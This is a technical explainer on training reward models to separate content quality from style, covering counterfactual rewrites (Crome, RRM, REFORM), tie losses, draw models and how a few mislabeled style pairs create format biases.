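Srivastava and colleagues rewrite responses using two prompts. In the first, they have a language model compare the chosen and rejected answers on a list of attributes that matter for the question, and tell it to "focus only on what is said, not how it's said". In the second, they supply the rejected answer and the comparison, and ask for a version of that answer with the chosen answer's content.

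According to the paper, the language model is instructed to keep the rejected answer's style, but the printed prompt never mentions style. It calls for the "original meaning and structure", which is hard to reconcile with replacing the content.

The list of attributes can also cause problems if it includes style. One question called for a table of two causes of global warming, and its listed attributes were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. A rewrite that matched the chosen answer on all five would also match its layout and length, removing the differences the pair needs. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the content never matches perfectly and that some of the style changes with it. Their final method instead uses ties under unrelated prompts, which require no further rewriting.

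### Crossing content with style

A single rewritten pair shows the effect of style on one answer. A full grid, with every content in every style, also shows whether that effect depends on the content. For the Moon question, a grid in the manner of RM-Bench looks like this:

| Style | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | The Moon turns once per orbit. | The Moon does not turn at all. |
| Detailed, plain text | The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go around Earth once, about 27 days. Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched. | The Moon does not turn on its axis at all while it goes around Earth, which takes about 27 days. Earth's gravity stopped its spin completely long ago. |
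| Detailed, Markdown | **Spin:** The Moon turns on its axis once in the time it takes to go around Earth once, about 27 days. **Cause:** Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched. | **Spin:** The Moon does not turn on its axis at all while it goes around Earth, which takes about 27 days. **Cause:** Earth's gravity stopped its spin completely long ago. |

Six responses make 15 pairs. Six of the pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones, and differ only in style. The other nine are RM-Bench's comparisons of right with wrong answers.

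The grid can also show whether a reward model's bonus for formatting depends on an answer's content, which requires restyling incorrect answers as well as correct ones. The test subtracts the correct plain answer's score from the correct Markdown answer's score, then does the same for the incorrect answers. If the two differences are equal, the bonus is fixed. If only the correct answer gains, the bonus depends on the content, much as the two-step rule in the previous section rewards length only in on-topic answers.

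Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind RRM) fill the last row of the grid with GPT-4o's original correct and incorrect answers, because these are usually detailed and formatted in Markdown. GPT-4o then removes the Markdown, with instructions to leave the content unchanged, and summarizes the plain-text version to produce the concise one.

In the first step, GPT-4o probably shortened the text as well as removing Markdown symbols. The average length of correct responses fell from 385 tokens to 172 in the safety domain and from 720 to 500 in mathematics, but only from 664 to 628 in code. Markdown symbols could hardly make up more than half of a safety answer.

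The correct and incorrect answers also differ in more than correctness. In the chat domain, GPT-4o made the incorrect answers by inserting factual errors into the correct ones, and the detailed incorrect answers ended up about 16% longer. In mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers per problem and picked one right and one wrong, so the two can differ in method and wording too. In the safety domain, only one of the two answers is a refusal.

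### Which response to rewrite

Most training methods build only part of a grid, and the comparisons they get depend on which response they rewrite. If we replace length with style in the toy model from the first section, a response's score is a × quality + b × style. Suppose the chosen response is one unit higher in quality than the rejected one, both have the same style, and each edit adds or removes one unit of style.

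| Edit | Comparison | Lead of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Add style to the rejected response | Original chosen against edited rejected | a − b |
| Remove style from the chosen response | Edited chosen against original rejected | a − b |
| Add style to the chosen response | Edited chosen against original rejected | a + b |
| Add style to both | Edited chosen against edited rejected | a |
| Add style to either one | Edited version against its own original | b |

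When the chosen response leads by a − b, labeling it the winner pushes the reward model to raise a or lower b. When it leads by a + b, as in the first section's example, the label pushes the model to raise both. Editing both responses tests content at a different level of style. Only the last comparison isolates b, and it needs just one response from the original pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues edit only the rejected response. This is fairly safe because that response was already worse, though a rewrite that adds useful information could close the gap. They use only pairs in which neither response already has the feature, and they create 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For length, they count the longer response in a pair as having the feature. Taken literally, this rule would leave almost no eligible pairs.

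He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use the same kind of pair without choosing the attributes in advance. They train a language model to describe the features that a given reward model scores highly, then pick out those that have little to do with quality. A rewriter adds one of these features to a rejected response with as few other changes as possible. They discard any result that lacks the feature or is no longer clearly worse than the chosen response.

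They also test the descriptions by editing responses in both directions. If a description is right, adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. With their best explainer for one reward model, adding the feature had the predicted effect for 65% of the proposed features, removing it did for 59%, and both did for only 48%. About a quarter of the features that passed the first test therefore failed the second, so testing in only one direction can be misleading.

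Editing chosen responses is less common, perhaps because shortening or simplifying a good answer can remove what made it good. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, make variants of both the chosen and rejected responses and pair each variant with the original version of the other response. They generate the variants from scratch. At each step, a language model proposes likely next words, and the method picks one that pushes the reward model toward scoring a good response low or a bad response high. In their tests, prompting a language model to change named attributes could produce bad responses that scored too high, but it largely failed to produce good responses that scored too low.

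### What the rewriting costs

Generating the text is cheap. In the Crome paper, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that 600,000 rewrites with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $120, compared with $300 for the 15 hours on eight A100 processors needed to train an RRM reward model. Those rewrites change content, but style rewrites of the same length would cost about the same.

At $0.40 per million output tokens, the estimate covers 500 tokens per rewrite. It leaves out the input tokens, and every request includes the question, the response and a list of instructions, so the full cost would be higher. Even so, spending the money on more ordinary data would have achieved little. With 50% more data, RRM's average on RewardBench went from 82.53% to 82.55%, while Crome reached 87.93%.

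Human judgment costs far more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid annotators a dollar for each comparison of an original and a rewritten response. At that rate, three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost $300, as much as the RRM training run.

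## Why add pairs in which the content is made worse?

Tied pairs penalize a reward model for preferring one style to another, but not for failing to prefer a good answer to a bad one. A model can therefore fit them all by giving every response the same score.

The original preference pairs prevent this collapse and also indirectly increase the weight on quality. In the toy model, where a score is a × quality + b × style, a typical chosen response scores a + b higher than the rejected one. If the ties push b to zero, that lead shrinks, and training can restore it only by raising a. But the original pairs are an imprecise signal of quality, because their answers differ in many ways at once and the labels are noisy. RRM's mismatched pairs give a clearer signal, but they vary only relevance. A content-degrading pair can vary any aspect of quality, and its label follows from the instruction to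 make the answer worse.

### How Crome makes its pairs

Srivastava and colleagues built Crome around such pairs. They start from about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to analyze and rewrite the answers. They call it the "oracle", although it has no special access to the truth. The procedure has five steps:

1. The oracle reads a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers and names five qualities that matter for that prompt. The instructions ask for "mutually exclusive" qualities.
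2. For each quality, it lists five things in an answer that would raise or lower it.
3. It rewrites the chosen answer five times, making one quality much worse each time, and the rejected answer five times, making one quality much better. The instructions say to preserve everything else.
4. A verification prompt compares each rewrite with its original. The rewrite passes only if the intended quality has changed noticeably and nothing else has.
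5. An ordinary reward model, trained on the original pairs, scores the new ones. As in RRM, a pair stays only if the model's probability is off by more than 0.2.

Each rewrite is paired with its original, which is preferred over a degraded copy but not over an upgraded one. The upgrades also keep the rewritten text from always being the rejected answer. With degradations alone, a reward model could fit the pairs by learning to recognize the oracle's writing and score it lower.

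The procedure generates about ten quality-changing pairs for every original pair, plus about ten tied pairs under unrelated prompts. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so steps 4 and 5 keep roughly one new pair in eight.

### One prompt and ten rewrites

The paper's worked example is the previous section's request for a table of two causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. The chosen one also explains how the gases warm the planet and notes that other causes exist. The rejected one explains less and ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The oracle named five qualities and produced these rewrites, in substance:

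| Quality | Chosen answer made worse | Rejected answer made better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims that the gases "make the sky brighter" and that the two causes are the same thing | Explains the greenhouse effect and the absorption of sunlight by dark surfaces |
| Completeness | Leaves both description cells empty | Explains how the gases cause warming and mentions other causes |
| Clarity | Drops the explanations of how each cause leads to warming | Explains how the gases cause warming and defines albedo as reflectivity |
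| Format | Runs the table together as plain text | Adds an introductory line and drops the reference to Table 1 |
| Conciseness | Adds chatter and repetition | Drops the table's header row and the reference to Table 1 |

Nine of the ten rewrites passed verification. The exception was the conciseness upgrade, which had barely shortened the text and had damaged the table.

The verification looks lenient. Emptying the description cells passed as a change in completeness alone, though it also made the result less clear. The completeness and clarity upgrades also add the same sentence about gases trapping heat, and the accuracy upgrade adds a close variant. One added fact can improve three of the five qualities, so they overlap.

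The oracle also missed a mistaken claim in the chosen answer, that cleared land reflects less sunlight. It usually reflects more, because forests tend to be darker than the fields that replace them. The labels are still correct, because they depend only on which answer in a pair is better, and the copy with the bright sky is still worse than its original.

Length is a more serious problem. In eight of the nine verified pairs, the better answer is also longer, though sometimes by only a few words. The exception is the pair with the padded copy of the chosen answer. Before the filter, these pairs therefore favor longer answers more consistently than ordinary preference data does. One example can't establish the rate for the whole dataset, but the cause is general. Improving an explanation usually adds words, and damaging it often removes some.

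### The recovery theorem

In their 2025 preprint, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, pairs like these reveal how much each quality contributes to the true reward. The conference version keeps only a remark about the size of the error. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each quality and each stylistic feature is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on the qualities, taken singly or two at a time, and most of the possible terms have no effect.
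- Each rewrite reverses exactly one quality and leaves the others as they were.
- Changing a quality never changes the style.

The learner in the theorem is also simpler than a reward model. It observes the exact difference in true reward between an answer and its rewrite, then picks the weights that reproduce all these differences with the smallest total size (the sum of their absolute values). With k qualities, ℓ stylistic features and m pairs, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most

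c × R × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m))

where c is a constant and R is the total size of the true weights outside a small group of the largest ones. If the true reward has few enough nonzero weights, R is zero and the learner recovers them exactly.

The number of stylistic features appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so twice as many pairs would keep that term the same. Nobody has to list the features either. Both properties make the result attractive, because a reward model could pick up any of a huge number of stylistic habits.

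However, the reason for the logarithm limits its significance. If an edit leaves style alone, an answer and its rewrite have the same stylistic features, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A two-point bonus for bullet points adds two points to both answers or to neither, so the pairs contain no evidence for or against it. The theorem's learner gives the bonus a weight of zero only because it favors small weights. The logarithm covers only combinations of style and content, such as accuracy counting for more in a bulleted answer.

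Ordinary reward model training has no comparable rule that sets unneeded weights to zero. Training on the original pairs makes the model favor longer answers to some extent, and adding perfect content edits would not change this. Reducing the preference for length requires other data, which in Crome is the tied pairs.

The bound is also loose when there are few qualities. Its proof requires the group of largest weights to have fewer than k/80 members, so with five qualities the group is empty. The bound on the error is then larger than the error from guessing that every weight is zero.

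Real rewrites break the assumptions to different degrees. The mildest violation is probably that accuracy is a matter of degree, not yes or no. A rewrite also can't change one quality at a time when the same sentence about trapped heat contributes to accuracy, completeness and clarity. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn that the sentence is good but not which quality makes it good, which matters little if all three deserve credit.

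The assumption that content never changes style fails most clearly for length, as the global-warming example shows. When the better answer is also longer, the lengths no longer cancel, so its lead becomes a + b and the pair can teach the reward model to prefer length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore reuse the rewritten pairs as ties under unrelated prompts.

### Is Crome more than distillation?

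Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. If Crome only transferred Gemini's opinions to a smaller model, the causal reasoning behind it would matter little. Srivastava and colleagues ran two tests of this. In one they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B-IT, a weaker model with openly available weights. In the other they had each oracle judge the RewardBench pairs itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the trained models are all pairwise preference models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT:

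| Category | Ordinary reward model | Gemini alone | Crome with Gemini | Gemma-3 alone | Crome with Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.2 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 63.4 | 69.1 | 72.7 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Safety | 76.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning | 84.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Average | 80.6 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

With the weaker oracle, Crome keeps about 60% of its average gain over the ordinary reward model. The proportion is about the same on reWordBench, where the ordinary model scores 60.0%, Crome with Gemma-3 67.9% and Crome with Gemini 73.1%. The method therefore works with either oracle, but a good part of its benefit depends on which one is used.

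Both Crome models also beat their own oracles on average, by 2.9 and 2.2 points. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the method does more than distill the oracle. But the comparison is not quite fair to the oracles, because they judged the test pairs without any list of qualities or special prompting. When they made the training data, they worked through one quality at a time, with notes on what affects it. The trained models also learned from UltraFeedback's labels, which the oracles didn't produce. In Chat, the ordinary reward model already beats both oracles, so Crome's lead over them there can't be due to the rewrites.

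The Safety scores look much like the result of distillation. Both oracles score about 86%, ten points above the ordinary reward model, and the Crome models score close to the oracles, one slightly above and one slightly below. The Reasoning scores are the best evidence for the authors' claim. The ordinary reward model and Gemma-3 each score about 85%, but the model trained with both sources of data scores 91%.

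One plausible explanation is that making a mistake is easier than finding one. If the oracle, a language model, changes a 7 to a 9 in the middle of a calculation, the result is fairly certain to be worse, even if the oracle would have missed the same error when judging the answer. The label is reliable mostly because the oracle was instructed to make the answer worse, so the reward model can learn distinctions that the oracle often misses when it compares two finished answers. The knowledge still comes from the oracle, and Srivastava and colleagues describe the method as drawing out its latent knowledge.

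A control experiment suggests that the choice of qualities matters too. When Srivastava and colleagues based the rewrites on five stylistic features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), accuracy on RewardBench was clearly lower than with the oracle's lists.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that Crome does more than copy the oracle's verdicts. A natural test of the broader claim would be to compare Crome with a reward model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, labeled directly by the oracle using its list of qualities. If Crome still performed better, the advantage would be due to the rewriting.

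### Visible damage and fluent errors

Some bad answers can be much more useful for training than others. For the prompt about the Moon's unchanging face, one could visibly damage the correct answer, as in "moon dont turn, gravity stopped it." One could also write the false but fluent paragraph from the first section, which claims that the Moon does not turn at all, or put that claim in a longer answer with headings and bold text.

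Suppose a reward model currently has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, so it cares more about style than quality. Each bad answer is one unit lower in quality than the original. The last column gives the strength of the push that training exerts, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct winner:

| Bad answer | Its style | Original's lead | Probability that the original wins | Effect of training |
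|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly damaged | One unit lower | a + b = 2 | 88% | Raises a and b, strength 0.12 |
| Fluent | The same | a = 0.5 | 62% | Raises a, strength 0.38 |
| Fluent and more polished | One unit higher | a − b = −1 | 27% | Raises a and lowers b, strength 0.73 |

The visibly damaged answer is nearly useless for training because the model already gives it a low score for its style. The small effect it does have is partly wrong, since it raises the reward for style as well as for quality. The model can score the fluent answer lower only because of what it claims. Training on the polished answer changes the model most and also corrects its preference for style.

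Crome's filter can therefore counter a preference for style, as RRM's seems to do. It would discard the visibly damaged answer, because the model's probability is above 80%, and keep the other two. In the global-warming example, it would probably remove the table with empty cells and keep the padded copy if the ordinary reward model favors longer answers. This may not remove the tilt toward longer answers, since a pair with a longer winner can also be kept when the model has low confidence in it.

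The harder a fluent error is to see, the harder it is to confirm that the label is right, and a supposed degradation may turn out to be harmless. If the pairs contained only polished errors, so that the worse answer always had the richer formatting, b would eventually fall below zero and the reward model would penalize a useful table.

### Writing attractive wrong answers on purpose

*OffsetBias* by Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identifies six biases, including length bias, in language models that judge other models' answers, and introduces a preference dataset to counter them. The rejected responses in the dataset are polished but bad answers that such a judge is likely to rate highly.

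To produce the worse answers, a language model either writes an answer containing a deliberate error or invents a new instruction related to the original one and answers that instead. For the Moon question, the second method might produce a well-organized explanation of the Moon's phases. That explanation covers the right subject and may be true throughout, but it doesn't explain why one side always faces Earth.

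Pairs with this second type of response resemble RRM's mismatched pairs, except that the response is much closer to the question. A reward model can reject candle-wax advice from the topic alone, but to reject the explanation of the phases it has to work out what was asked. These pairs should therefore still provide a useful training signal after random mismatches have become too easy.

Crome makes its degraded answers by editing the original, so most of the wording stays the same. A bad answer written from scratch differs from the good one in many more ways, so the pair isolates the error much less well. But it is closer to what a reward model scores in use, where competing answers are usually written separately. Whoever writes it also has to anticipate what will appeal to the judge.

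### Searching for what the reward model gets wrong

REFORM, the word-by-word search by Pathmanathan and Huang from the previous section, uses the reward model's own scores as a guide, so it can in principle exploit a bias that nobody has anticipated.

The search uses two language models. One follows the preferences in the training data and writes good responses, and the other, trained on the same data with the labels reversed, writes bad ones. Let y be the response so far and w a possible next word or piece of a word. For a good response, the method picks from the few likeliest continuations the w that minimizes

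r(x, y + w) − α log π(w | x, y)

r is the reward model's score, π is the probability from the language model, and α determines how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign, which with a positive α would favor unlikely words.) For a bad response, the search picks the w that maximizes r + α log π, with π from the second language model. The reward model was trained on complete responses but scores unfinished ones during the search, so its guidance is only approximate.

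Pathmanathan and Huang run the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They keep a good variant if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad variant if it scores above the original chosen one. They then add these pairs to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the reward model from scratch.

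On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for RRM's version. The 4,253 added pairs are almost exactly two for each pair selected, so either the reward model misjudged nearly every variant or the reported total includes variants it judged correctly.

To test the result, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter the test responses by padding them, or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, though REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to distinguish from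 chance.

The labels are the weak point. In Crome, the instruction specifies what is wrong with a degraded answer. In REFORM, a response is labeled good because it came from a model trained to write good responses, even though the search steered it toward low scores from the reward model. If the reward model is partly right about quality, this search will also tend to find responses that aren't very good, and labeling them as winners would teach the reward model a mistake. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to assess how often the variants were good or bad as intended, but they trained on the automatic labels. They suggest that human annotators could label the variants instead.

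## Should a style-only pair be labeled a tie or a preference?

When a rewriter is told to degrade a response's content, the original is labeled as preferred, but an instruction to change only the style doesn't determine a label. Whoever builds the pair has to decide whether the new style is better, worse or equally good, and the reward model learns that decision.

Take the plain Moon answer and its list version. A developer could choose among four training signals:

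- **Tie:** both versions should get the same score.
- **Styled version loses:** the plain answer wins every such pair.
- **Both labels:** the pair appears equally often with each version as the winner.
- **Crossed pair:** the correct plain answer beats a list with the false claim that the Moon doesn't turn, so the two responses differ in content as well as style.

Labeling a style-only pair a tie means assuming that the styling has exactly zero value, which is easy to defend for a stray emoji but harder for a useful list. Labeling the styled version the loser means assuming that the styling is always harmful, with no limit on how harmful. Labeling the pair both ways, with each version preferred once, has the same effect as a tie, as shown below.

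Labeling a crossed pair requires the fewest assumptions. The label is right whether the list is slightly helpful, slightly annoying or neither, as long as a false claim matters more than the list does. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs are of this type.

The crossed pair also constrains the reward model less. In the toy model, the plain correct answer leads by a − b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the lead is two points and the loss is only 0.13, yet the model still scores a list higher than plain text with the same facts. Crossed pairs alone therefore keep b small compared with a but do not force it to zero. If the data contain an equal number of pairs in which the better answer has the list, the gradients on b cancel exactly at b = 0, because the leads a + b and a − b are then equal.

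### The tie loss

Let d be the score of the styled version minus the score of the plain one. The usual loss is −log σ(d) if the styled version wins and −log σ(−d) if the plain one wins. The tie loss is the average of the two:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The gradient, which is the slope of the loss as d changes, shows how hard training pushes. For a styled winner it is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative, so training raises d. For a plain winner it is σ(d), which is always positive, so training lowers d. The average is

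gradient of the tie loss = σ(d) − ½

This is zero when d = 0 and has the same sign as d everywhere else. Training therefore moves the two scores together from either side and stops when they meet. A preference label has no such stopping point:

| Styled version's lead d | Tie loss | Tie gradient | Loss if the styled version must lose | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
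| 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 1.13 | −0.38 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

At d = 2, both labels push the styled version's score down, the preference label more than twice as hard. At d = 0, the reward model scores the two versions equally and the tie label no longer pushes, but the preference label still pushes the styled version down with a strength of 0.50. At d = −2, the model penalizes the list heavily. The tie label now pushes the styled version's score back up, while the preference label still pushes it weakly in the wrong direction, further down.

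When the reward difference d is small, the tie loss is close to 0.69 + d²/8, so it acts like a penalty on the squared difference. When the difference is large, the gradient levels off at ½. The tie loss is never below 0.69, so a tied pair always adds to the reported training loss, even when the model gives both responses the same reward.

Srivastava and colleagues train Crome on the sum of this loss and the ordinary one, weighted equally. Their printed formula has an extra minus sign, which taken literally would reward the model for scoring tied responses as differently as possible. The same formulas hold for the pairwise preference models in the main Crome and RRM experiments if d is the log-odds that the model prefers the styled version.

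Both methods filter pairs by the distance between the ordinary reward model's probability and 0.5. This distance is also the size of the tie gradient, so the filter discards the ties that would have changed that model least. The cutoff of 0.2 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85.

### Opposite labels in equal numbers

Suppose that the styled version wins in a share q of the copies of a pair and the plain version wins in the rest. The average loss is

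−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

and its gradient is σ(d) − q. With q = ½ this is exactly the tie loss, so opposite labels in equal numbers train the model toward the same point as ties do.

Random labels lead to the same result less smoothly. If each pair receives a single random label, every pair still pushes an indifferent model by ½ in one direction or the other, and these pushes cancel only over many pairs. A large model trained for several passes could also memorize which version won in each pair. Including both labels of a pair in the same training step avoids these problems, but is equivalent to using the tie loss.

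The average loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, or d = log(q / (1 − q)). Annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data picked the structured response in 65.5% of the relevant pairs, so a reward model that matched them would give structure a lead of about 0.64 points. Labeling the pairs as ties would reduce that lead to zero.

The responses in those pairs also differed in content, so the 0.64 may partly reflect other ways in which the responses with lists were better. Measuring the value of the list itself would require showing people true style-only pairs and counting their choices. If they still favored the list 55% of the time, a label of q = 0.55 would train the model to score the list version 0.20 higher, while a tie label would remove a preference that readers have.

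### Ties dilute a bias and reversed labels cancel it

The original data keep pulling toward the artifact while the added pairs pull against it. Leave quality aside and suppose that 100 original pairs favor the styled response 65.5% of the time. Adding t tied pairs moves the balance to the point where

σ(b) = (65.5 + t/2) / (100 + t)

Without ties, b is 0.64. It falls to 0.31 with 100 ties, 0.16 with 300 and 0.06 with 900. Each added tie weakens the preference for style, but no number of ties removes it completely.

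Labeling the styled version as the loser removes the bias with fewer pairs than ties do. Adding 31 such pairs brings the styled version's wins to 65.5 out of 131, exactly half, so b becomes zero. Adding 100 gives b = −0.72, a penalty for style larger than the original bonus. Choosing the right number therefore requires knowing how large the bias is. Ties don't require this estimate, because in this example adding too many of them can't push b below zero.

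In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study the random-label version for DPO, which they call tie training. They analyze log-linear policies, a simplified kind of language model in which each feature of a response has one weight. They identify two ways preference training picks up a feature that doesn't matter. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with one that does matter, so that training gives it some of the credit. More data from the same source doesn't remove either effect.

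A tie label's usefulness depends on the labeler's accuracy in judging the two responses equal. A discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this paper, gives an example in which nobody can observe quality directly, but careful inspection tracks it well and a quick glance less well. Training on ties chosen by careful inspection will reduce the weight on whatever impresses at a glance. One commenter concedes that these ties can't correct mistakes made in the careful inspection.

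### Which ties are worth training on

Since the tie gradient is zero at d = 0, training on a tie that the model already scores equally does not change the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs, compute the score difference for every candidate tie, and keep those with the largest differences in either direction. Under an assumption about how the candidates are distributed, they prove that no other rule based only on the score differences does better on average, at least while the added ties have little total weight.

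In one test, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned through DPO to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's real value depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus some noise. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlated positively with value in the training data and negatively in the test data. Each tie consisted of a winning hotel and a copy with those seven fields replaced. The model reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 ties selected by score difference and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where emojis correlated with safe responses during training, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrank as the selection approached the whole pool, because both methods then select mostly the same ties.

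A tie with a large score difference may not help when several stylistic features vary at once. Suppose a reward model gives two points for extra length and one for bold text, and a tie pairs a long plain answer with a short bold one. The long answer scores one point higher, so training the model to score them equally lowers the reward for length but raises the reward for bold text. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested a more demanding rule that estimates each tie's effect on all the irrelevant features together. It did about as well as the simple rule in most settings and worse on the emoji task.

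In these experiments, the tie labels were correct by construction, or close to it. If a language model did the rewriting, selecting pairs by score difference would concentrate wrong labels, as RRM's filter can, because it would favor pairs where the rewrite lost a fact and the reward model scored it lower as a result. *Selective Tie Learning* does not establish how to build reliable ties from natural text.

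### Models with a separate outcome for ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes, so the tie loss treats a tie as half a win for each side. Statisticians extended the formula long ago for contests that can end in a draw. In the version of Rao and Kupper (1967), a judge notices a difference only if it is large enough. With d as the first response's lead and α ≥ 0 as the threshold,

P(first wins) = σ(d − α)
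P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead makes the chances of a first win, a tie and a second win proportional to

exp(d/2) : ν : exp(−d/2)

where a larger ν means more ties. With ν = 1, two equally good responses tie a third of the time. When one leads by two points, the chances are 67% for a win, 24% for a tie and 9% for a loss.

Fitting either model to a pair labeled as a tie also draws the scores together until d = 0. In Davidson's model, the gradient is half the difference between the two win probabilities. At d = 2 and ν = 1, it is 0.29, compared with 0.38 for the tie loss. The gradient approaches that of the tie loss as ν approaches zero and shrinks as ν grows, because a larger ν already gives a tie a higher probability.

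The extra parameter, α or ν, is useful when annotators may answer "about the same", because it lets the reward model learn how often they do. But the developer chooses how many artificial ties to add, so an estimate of the parameter from them would mostly reflect that choice.

*TODO* (2024) applies the idea to language models by adding a tie outcome to the Bradley-Terry model. It builds a variant of DPO on the result and compares it with ordinary DPO using Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on tests that include RewardBench. The method is meant for learning from preference data that contain ties, not for removing a stylistic bias. RRM and Crome keep the two-outcome formula.

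### Crome with different kinds of ties

Srivastava and colleagues compared several sources of tied pairs while keeping the label the same. All the models learned from the original pairs and from the pairs with improved or damaged content. One had no ties at all. The others had ties under irrelevant prompts, ties between a response and its paraphrase, "causally aligned" ties (which give the rejected answer the content of the chosen one), or a mixture. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored above or below RRM:

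| Tied pairs added | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant prompt | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant prompt and causally aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

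These numbers come from the labels on the paper's bar charts, read in legend order. In that order, the RewardBench category scores give the correct average, which supports this reading.

In the paper's charts, only some kinds of tie helped on each benchmark, although its text claims that every kind beats having none. On RewardBench, paraphrase and causally aligned ties score 0.1 to 0.2 points below no ties. On reWordBench, irrelevant-prompt ties score about a point below no ties, though elsewhere the paper gives the model with those ties a 9.1-point lead over RRM, which would put it level with no ties. None of these gaps is large enough to show that ties do harm.

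Nearly all the variation on RewardBench is in the Chat Hard category. Without ties, Crome scores 7 points below RRM there, and only irrelevant-prompt ties close that gap. Adding them raises Crome's Chat Hard score by 7.7 points and barely changes its scores in the other three categories. The gain is far larger than chance would explain, since the final model's Chat Hard score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three training runs.

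Doing well on Chat Hard depends on close attention to the prompt. A tie under an irrelevant prompt trains this, because the model can score the two answers equally only if it detects that neither fits. Paraphrases and causally aligned answers don't train this because they are both on topic.

The order reverses on reWordBench, where causally aligned ties gain 3.3 points over no ties. This is what one would expect if off-topic ties allow the model to use the two-step rule and on-topic ties don't. The mixture does fairly well on both benchmarks, so the model seems to learn different things from the two sources of ties.

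RRM performed about as well without its tied pairs, possibly because the model already learns relevance from the mismatched pairs. Crome has no mismatched pairs with a winner, so its model has more to learn from the off-topic ties. Neither project compared the two labels for style-only pairs, which would require training on the same pairs once as ties and once with the plain version as the winner.

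### How few wrong labels create a bias

A wrong label on a style-only pair does more damage than an ordinary labeling error, because the reward model can fit it only by changing how it scores style. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, but only 1,000 in which exactly one response has bold text, and bold text wins half of those. Now add 700 pairs in which a bold copy beats the identical plain text. These additions make up only 0.7% of the data, but bold text now wins 1,200 of the 1,700 pairs where it differs, or 71%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.88 points. The other 99,000 pairs don't reduce the bonus, because it applies to both responses or neither and so cancels out.

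Experiments with planted biases support the same conclusion. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported that biased pairs making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng et al., 2025) later used format as one of three biases for testing DIR, a method that penalizes a reward model when its internal representation reveals a named feature. Reportedly, 0.7% of the pairs in its format data favored bold text and 1.4% favored lists.

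This sensitivity makes small corrective datasets possible, but it also makes consistent labeling mistakes more harmful. If a rewriter's list versions are consistently better because they add facts, a few hundred pairs that label them as losers could teach the model to penalize both lists and added facts. Labeling the same pairs as ties would do less damage, since the gradient with respect to the score difference is at most ½ in magnitude and falls to zero when the scores are equal.

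### Reversing the label with a weight

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) deliberately use reversed labels and calculate how much weight to give them. They train a language model rather than a reward model, but the loss has the same form. To teach the model new facts, they first train it on texts that contain the facts, then apply DPO to pairs in which a reference answer is "chosen" and the model's own answer is "rejected".

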